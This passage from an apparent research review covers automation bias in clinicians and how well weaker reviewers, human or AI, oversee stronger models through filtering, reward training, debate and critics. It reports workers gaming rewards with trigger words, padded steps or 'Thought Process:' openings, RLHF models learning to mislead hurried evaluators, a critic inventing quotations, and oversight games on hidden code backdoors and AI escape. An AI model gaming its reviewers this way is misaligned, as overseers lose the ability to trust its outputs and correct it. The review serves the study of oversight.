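Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary practice.

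In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI. The readers therefore seem to have trusted the AI more when it flagged nothing than when it raised an alarm, although seeing the cases a second time may have affected both results.

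Eye-tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less when the AI had missed the cancer, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this. The change seems too small to explain a 32-point drop, and readers may also have dismissed spots they did look at.

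AI can raise readers' overall sensitivity even if their sensitivity drops sharply on the cancers it misses. Suppose the AI marks 90% of cancers, and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the other 10%. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, so the AI still raises overall sensitivity if its marks add more than about 3.6 points on the cancers it does find. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong, so their results can't show the overall effect.

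Expertise may protect readers better in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with a false AI alarm as unremarkable when reading without the AI, but only 23% after seeing the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, the study could have missed a small effect on the experts.

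### Deference to language models

Training in using AI doesn't prevent deference either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with bad advice was probably about twice as large.

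The doctors didn't have to consult the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, but not compared with no advice.

People with a large negative skill gap know even less that could help them judge a model's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-option questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an older model that the researchers knew was right on three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers.

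Participants moved towards the model's answer about half as far (in log-odds) when it was wrong as when it was right, so they weren't deferring blindly. Some exposed contradictions by asking the model the same question in different ways. In a second version, participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, because they also followed the model less when it was right.

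Reviewers can also trust a good source too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from an AI. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

Experiments on human–AI teams indicate how often too much or too little trust cancels the benefit of a second opinion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In over 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, much as a reviewer does. The results are in standard deviations, so different tasks can be compared.

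On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone, but when the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, for example, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they did worse than the AI alone because they sometimes overruled it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Choosing between two answers with no sign of which to trust can't be more accurate than always taking the better judge's answer, so these people must have known something about when to trust the AI, such as which birds they found hard to recognise. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest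 that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on their own judgement.

Newer AI hasn't removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

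### Hiding the first answer

The obvious remedy for deference is to have the reviewer reach a verdict before seeing the worker's. Pesapane advises radiologists in training to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. But a reviewer who can't see the work has to do the whole task, and loses the advantage that checking a step is easier than finding it. Reviewers can regain some of that advantage by solving the problem first and then reading the steps, but they then have to do both the task and the review.

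Blinding also produces more disagreements for someone to settle. In the 1,000-question example, the independent reviewer flags 260 answers, while the one who defers half the time flags 130.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and others answered first and could then revise. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw the AI's diagnoses first and 82% when they answered first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but seeing the AI first gave clearly better scores on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first also took about 15% longer.

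The AI alone scored about 87%, so anchoring on its answers usually did no harm. Blinding should be more useful when the first answer is often wrong, or when the reviewer is more skilled than the worker.

The doctor's answers also influenced the AI. When it received them with the case, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it worked alone. The AI had been told to ignore the doctor's answers, so it is safer to leave them out. Everett and colleagues link this influence to the way models trained to win approval tend to agree with their users.

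Hiding the first answer from the reviewer can't remove mistakes that the reviewer would make anyway. In *Verification Mirage*, models answered questions about medical images again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. They repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Some repeats may be coincidences on questions with few possible answers.

Asking the model a narrower question worked better. Suppose its first answer places a patient's fluid on the left, but a fresh attempt places it on the right. The model is then given the image again, without either answer, and asked only which side the fluid is on. In a test, this extra check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The full method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative that only hid the first answer. The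 method still depends on the fresh attempt producing a different answer, so it can miss an error that the model makes every time.

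## Training a model on the verdicts of a weaker reviewer

A missed error spoils one answer when a reviewer only filters or corrects work, but when the verdicts serve as training rewards, approving an error makes the worker more likely to repeat it. Because the worker gradually adapts to the reviewer, a catch rate measured before training may be based on errors the worker no longer makes.

### One training loop with step scores

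Many of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. With step scores, one round looks like this:

1. The worker writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The reviewer scores each step.
3. A program subtracts the group's average score from each step's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores.
4. The program adjusts the worker so that steps with a positive result become more likely and steps with a negative result become less likely.

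Suppose the problem is to solve x² = 5x. The right first step is to rewrite it as x(x − 5) = 0, which gives 0 and 5. Dividing both sides by x is a tempting mistake that loses the solution 0. Of four attempts, two factor the equation, one makes an algebra slip and one divides by x. The reviewer approves one factoring, wrongly rejects the other, catches the slip and wrongly approves the division. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which step 3 turns into +1, −1, −1 and +1, so training reinforces the faulty division as strongly as the approved factoring.

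Suppose the worker at first factors 50% of the time, slips 40% of the time and divides by x 10% of the time. The reviewer approves 90% of the factorings, none of the slips and all of the divisions. As a simplification of GRPO, assume that over many rounds, the new share of each kind of step is proportional to its old share times its approval rate.

| Rounds of training | Right step | Slip | Division by x | Steps approved | Catch rate |
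|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 55% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 92% | 0% |
| 10 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 94% | 0% |
| 20 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 96% | 0% |

Accuracy jumps at first because the slips disappear, then falls below where it started. The approval rate rises throughout, so anyone watching only the rewards would see steady progress. The reviewer hasn't changed, but its catch rate has dropped from 80% to zero because the only errors left are the ones it misses.

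The division takes over because the reviewer approves it more often than factoring, the correct step. If the reviewer caught the division 20% of the time, the division's approval rate would be 80%, below the 90% for factoring, and it would slowly disappear. If the reviewer never rejected correct steps, the division's share would rise to 17% and stay there. A weak reviewer can therefore train a worker well if it rejects every common error at least slightly more often than it rejects correct work.

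### Random errors and errors a worker can exploit

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with verdicts on whole answers. If p is the worker's accuracy, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, their result is

growth rate of p = η(c − f) p²(1 − p)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Accuracy rises if c exceeds f and falls if f exceeds c, which is the same condition that decides whether filtering helps. The equation describes only the current direction, because c and f can change during training. In the example above, c − f starts at +0.7 and is −0.1 after one round.

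When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the verdicts on a small model's Python programs, accuracy rose or fell as the equation predicts. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because the worker can't learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training on clean verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

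Errors with a pattern do much more damage. In another experiment in the same review, a checker rewarded wrong answers that used the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. As the example above would suggest, the worker did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Workers can also exploit flaws that nobody planted. One language model reviewer tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the worker's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

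A reviewer's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how well it will work in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models judged mathematics answers more accurately than rule-based checkers in fixed tests, but that workers exploited them more easily during training. Reviewers that only output a score were harder to exploit than those that wrote out their reasoning.

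A model trained on a flawed reviewer's verdicts doesn't always learn to exploit the flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through. In three model families, the share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat or fell during training, though close to half of the wrongly given reward still went to programs with real bugs. There is little direct evidence on how catch rates change during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites one process reward model that lost accuracy as training went on, but reports that nobody has directly measured how much more often a worker produces exploitable errors than a fixed test would suggest.

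### When the reviewers are people in a hurry

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the worker to get high scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a worker more accurate or only more convincing.

The study used two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Its rewards came either from a general model of chatbot users' preferences or from a model of people's judgements on this specific task. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. These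 reviewers didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Evaluators' catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

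The workers' true accuracy barely changed. The catch rates cover only questions that the worker got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the drop. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. Those programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained workers on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

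The evidence from the story questions now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the stories so short that the worker couldn't work out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. This time the worker's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with its reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. In the programming task, the code had cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, so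 that result may hold up better.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. This fairly describes many hurried reviewers, but it limits the finding to reviewers who lack the information to tell right from wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that systems trained on feedback from their users have misled people in practice.

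### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A worker doesn't have to copy its reviewer's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained small models on true labels, used them to label new examples, and trained much larger models on those imperfect labels. The larger models nearly always became more accurate than the small ones.

To measure how much more accurate, Burns and colleagues also trained each large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The share of the gap that the weak labels recover is

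(accuracy after weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model scores 60%, the large model scores 70% after learning from its labels, and the ceiling is 80%, the large model has recovered 50% of the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling. A large model that copied all of the weak model's mistakes would recover 0%.

On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was above 40% when the two models were close in size, but near zero with the weakest labellers. It was usually only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. This result matters most for training on verdicts, because models that predict these preferences supply the rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

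Burns and colleagues propose that a large model can outperform the weaker model that labeled its training data because it already knows much of what it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The weak model's errors also seem hard to imitate, since larger models agreed with them less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues improved the results by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. When the largest model trained on the weakest model's labels, this raised the median share of the performance gap it recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the large model started to learn the weak model's errors.

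This setup tests the weak reviewer less severely than the GRPO loop does. The labels were fixed, and the large model only learned to predict them. It didn't produce new work for the weak model to judge, so it could not find wrong answers that the weak model would approve.

### Exploiting the division into steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a worker on the verdicts of a process reward model that had learned without human labels or an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became that step's label. They used these labels to train a 14-billion-parameter reviewer to explain and judge every step before giving a final verdict, which served as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter worker.

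On three sets of competition problems, the worker's average accuracy rose from about 30% to 41.1% when it trained with the step reviewer, compared with 38% when it trained on true answers. The step reviewer may have done better because it could reject faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. But the reviewer was twice the worker's size, and its labels came from an even larger model. The experiment therefore shows that training can succeed without an answer key, but not that it can succeed with a weaker reviewer.

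Written explanations seem to have mattered more than step verdicts. The worker reached 34.0% with a reviewer that judged every step but explained nothing, hardly better than the 33.5% it reached with a reviewer that gave only a final verdict.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the worker for matching the most common answer among its own 16 attempts. At first the worker was about as accurate as one trained on true answers, but its accuracy collapsed after about 150 rounds. It had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Because the worker's own majority answer served as the reviewer, nothing outside the worker could correct an error that its attempts shared.

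The process reward model also had weaknesses. Unless the program enforced a strict format, the worker learned to add an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The reviewer gave full marks for the added problem, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.

Rewarding steps directly also let the worker game the reward by changing how it divided its solutions into steps. In one version, 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps that the reviewer marked as right. One bad step in five lowers that part of the reward by a fifth, but one in twenty lowers it by only a twentieth, so the worker padded its solutions with trivial steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Another version divided the step reward by the number of steps, and the worker learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

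The best version, which reached 44.0%, ignored step verdicts that conflicted with the verdict on the whole solution. It too led to padding unless the researchers penalised extra steps.

### Using step scores only when the answer check can't help

An answer check is harder to exploit, but the worker learns nothing from it when every attempt at a problem fails, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem and they all score zero. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that every attempt failed on 46% of one set of training problems for a worker with 1.5 billion parameters.

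The method uses step scores only on problems where every attempt is wrong. A process reward model scores the steps, and each step's reward also includes the scores of later steps, so a step gets credit for the steps it leads to. When some attempts are right and others wrong, only the final answers count. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter worker's accuracy after training with different rewards.

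| Reward | Grade-school problems | AMC contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 15.1% |
| All step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| The same, but only when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.7% |

Most of the protection comes from limiting when the step scores count. The worker exploited a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, more than four times its own size. The damage varies greatly between workers, since a worker with 7 billion parameters lost almost nothing on the grade-school problems when it trained on the multiplied scores.

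VeriGate also scores each step relative to the other steps in the group, so a style of writing that raises every score by the same amount gives the worker no advantage. A trick that appears in only some of the attempts would still help it.

A second reviewer can reveal this kind of exploitation. On hard problems, the worker trained on multiplied scores received an average score of 0.51 from the reviewer it had trained on but only 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's worker averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. But both workers got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so better scores from the second reviewer did not mean more right answers.

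Agrawal and colleagues still need an answer key, so their method doesn't help when nobody knows the answer. It also relies on step scores for the problems the worker finds hardest, but those scores matched true correctness less closely on harder problem sets. For the larger worker, the gains over the answer check ranged from zero to 3.6 points across six benchmarks.

### What researchers can prove when the worker reacts

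*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a worker that proposes one step at a time and a reviewer that accepts each step or asks for another. If each proposal has a 50% chance of being right, a ten-step solution without review is right about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect reviewer, the worker needs about two proposals per step, or 20 in total.

The reviewer in the proof starts out imperfect and learns from an expert's corrections. After enough training problems, the system very probably reaches a state in which it returns either a full solution or "I don't know", and wrong solutions are rare. How rare depends on how many wrong steps the reviewer could approve while learning. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

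- The reviewers that the learning method can choose from include one that agrees with the expert on every step.
- The expert's labels are always right.
- New problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.
- A reviewer can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps.
- On most problems, after any right beginning, the worker has at least some minimum chance of proposing a right next step. A group of workers can meet this condition together.

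The guarantee allows the worker to react to rejections in the middle of a problem, as long as it keeps that minimum chance. But nobody trains the worker, so it can't learn over thousands of problems which errors the reviewer misses. The guarantee also doesn't cover a reviewer whose only teacher is fallible.

If there are 1,024 possible sets of rules, a reviewer that must never approve a wrong step may reject correct work up to 1,023 times before it finds the correct set. A reviewer that may err in both directions need make at most 10 mistakes. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use for the strict case, allowing the reviewer to miss one error reduces the total to one mistake.

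A reviewer also needs to train on the consequences of its own mistakes. A wrong rejection can push the worker towards errors it would otherwise almost never make. Records of a perfect expert reviewing the worker contain no wrong rejections, so they don't show those errors. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a reviewer that learns from m such records must either reject a substantial share of right work or let wrong solutions through at a rate of about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the rules. If the reviewer instead reviews the worker's output itself during training and the expert labels the results, the rate falls to about 1/m. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the rate drops from 1% to 0.01%.

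## Measured oversight across a capability gap, with and without help

Proofs like this one depend on assumptions about what the reviewer can learn. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. The overseer stands in for the reviewer and the opponent for the worker.

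### From a rating gap to a chance of success

The study rates models with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two scores gives the chance of winning:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

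Each model has a general score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, and two scores in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. Engels and colleagues link general ability to skill in a game with a line that starts flat, rises, then flattens again. On the lower plateau, a model can't play at all, and a small improvement in general ability doesn't help. On the upper plateau, it already plays as well as the game allows, like an adult at tic-tac-toe. Once both sides are on the upper plateau, a larger gap in general ability no longer affects the result.

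All three parts of the line appeared in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. The oversight games are more complicated:

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
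| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden enemy | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Rises | Stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

The last column shows the gap in general ability, and the gap in the game itself can be larger or smaller. Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time, so debate is less safe than it looks beside the other games.

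### Splitting a large gap into smaller ones

A weak model might oversee a much stronger one through a chain. It first oversees a model that is only slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the links' chances. The percentages in the table are for the best number of links in each game.

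Suppose that skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able. The final opponent is 800 points stronger in general ability.

- With one link, the overseer is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time.
- With two links, each opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability, which cancels the overseer's advantage. Each link holds 50% of the time, and both hold 25% of the time.
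- With four links, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game. Each link holds 76% of the time, and all four hold 33% of the time.

A fifth link would slightly lower the overall success rate, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Even the best chain here fails two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, splitting the gap into two links would lower the success rate from 1.0% to 0.8%.

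### How far the games carry over to real work

Engels and colleagues ran games only for single links and calculated the results for chains. They treated the links as independent, but in practice an error in one could make a later failure more or less likely. They also assumed that an overseer who wins a game has made the opponent trustworthy enough to be the next overseer, which they did not test.

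Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing real work, but its win rate isn't a catch rate either, because the opponent also loses if its hidden flaw doesn't function. More capable opponents won more often because they produced more functioning flaws, which were no harder to detect than those of less capable opponents. In the mathematics experiments by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers caught stronger workers' errors less often. The programs in Backdoor Code were also short, and people could often see the flaws easily.

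The opponents were following instructions to deceive, whereas most of the errors discussed in earlier sections were honest mistakes. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a reviewer will catch a mistake in ordinary work. The finding that the effect of a given gap depends heavily on the task is more useful.

### Debates in front of a weaker reviewer

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed helping a weak reviewer by having two strong models argue for opposite answers. This method is often compared with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for one answer and the reviewer can question the model.

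Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the reviewers ranged from the much weaker Gemma7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In some tasks the debaters had an article that the reviewer couldn't see. In others the reviewer had the same information as the debaters, so any gap between them was in skill. The table compares debate with the reviewer answering alone, without the article.

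| Reviewer | Debaters have a hidden article | Both sides have the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma7B | No gain | Debate is worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate is better | Debate is slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate is better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate is better | Debate is worse |

Debate thus helped most when the reviewer lacked information. Even then, giving the reviewer the article worked better than any debate. When the gap was in skill, the weakest reviewer seemed unable to use the arguments, and the strongest could get little new information from copies of itself.

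A separate analysis covered 12 logic problems that Gemini Pro 1.5, as reviewer, misjudged after a debate. The reviewer's own logical errors explained 11 of the misjudgments. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the reviewer didn't use that information.

Debate did better than consultancy on text questions, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancy, reviewers found its wrong answers about as convincing as its right ones. With an opposing debater, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

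A stronger adviser can help or harm a reviewer, depending on whether anyone argues against it. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reviewers agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In the experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, stronger debaters made the reviewer slightly more accurate.

### What a critic adds

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why such results vary. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and then defended its answer. In one of the two conditions, a critic based on the same model also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker reviewer then judged the answer. Accuracy is macro-F1, which averages separate scores for right and wrong answers, so a reviewer that approves everything scores poorly. The last column gives the share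 of correct verdicts in which the reviewer worked through the answer itself.

| Worker and critic | Reviewer | Skill gap in points | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Verdicts with real checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | −8.5 | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −8.7 | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −13.2 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
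| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −31.7 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | −50.0 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |

The skill gap doesn't predict which pairs benefit. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but only one gained, and its gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer checked the critic's claims. Catch rates in these pairs rose by 7 to 10 points, with little change in false alarms. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the reviewer at this, and the reviewer tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it.

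Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a careful reviewer would gain from a mediocre critic, though in principle one could. Suppose a reviewer working alone flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while a critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. A reviewer who accepts every objection will match the critic's rates, and so raise five times as many false alarms as when working alone. But a reviewer who upholds 90% of the objections to wrong answers and 10% of the objections to right ones will catch 63% of wrong answers and flag 5% of right ones. Testing an objection can also take less skill than finding the error. A reviewer who doesn't test objections has to decide how far to trust the critic, and may misjudge it.

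Further rounds of argument added almost nothing beyond the critic's first statement. In the code experiments, a second independent defence of an answer was not an adequate substitute for a critic.

### Critics during training

Critics can also help a reviewer whose verdicts serve as training rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a worker model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a smaller reviewer that did not change during training. The reviewer could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The worker started with a slightly lower solve rate and soon overtook the reviewer.

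Without a critic, the worker's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic that trained alongside the worker, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. Training on an answer key reached 77.3% accuracy. The critic's stability matters more than its higher peak, because without an answer key nobody knows when to stop training.

The researchers then weakened the reviewer by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. A critic still helped, and letting the worker answer the critic helped more. With both, training worked almost as well as it had with the normal reviewer and a critic the worker couldn't answer. The normal reviewer gained nothing from the worker's answers, so more debate may be worthwhile when the skill gap is larger.

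But the critic also learned to exploit the reviewer. In early tests it wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, until the researchers limited how long the objections could be. It often made up quotations when it faced the weakened reviewer. A critic trained on true answers learned to recognise errors well but improved slowly at convincing the reviewer of them.

Asking the worker to write its solutions in numbered steps, with no critic, gave worse results than ordinary training, so visible steps alone didn't make this reviewer harder to fool. The researchers suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics.

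### Letting the advisers settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving less for the weak reviewer to decide. Two stronger models that disagree look for the specific point causing the disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, reviewers were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with debate. Picking one of the two models at random would give about the same accuracy as debate.

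The gain comes largely from the advisers correcting each other. If they settle on a wrong answer, the reviewer will usually accept it. The method also assumes that both advisers are honestly looking for the truth. Using it is therefore closer to delegating the decision than to reviewing it.

### Critics that help people find bugs

People can also review with help from a critic model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. CriticGPT caught more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

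CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, and they deleted its comments more often than they added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

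In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique found a serious one in 24% of cases, so most of its objections didn't reveal a serious problem. A second contractor working without a critique gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

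### People judging AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test of debate with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a group that heard from a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

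The improvement is encouraging but easy to overestimate. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, so its final score is uncertain by about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

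Among AI reviewers judging the same debates, help raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma7B also did better without help in the 2024 experiments.

### Evidence, suggestions and smaller tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied a wider gap between people and AI in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Across eight sets of questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer from several people was right 49.9% of the time. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% after seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations.

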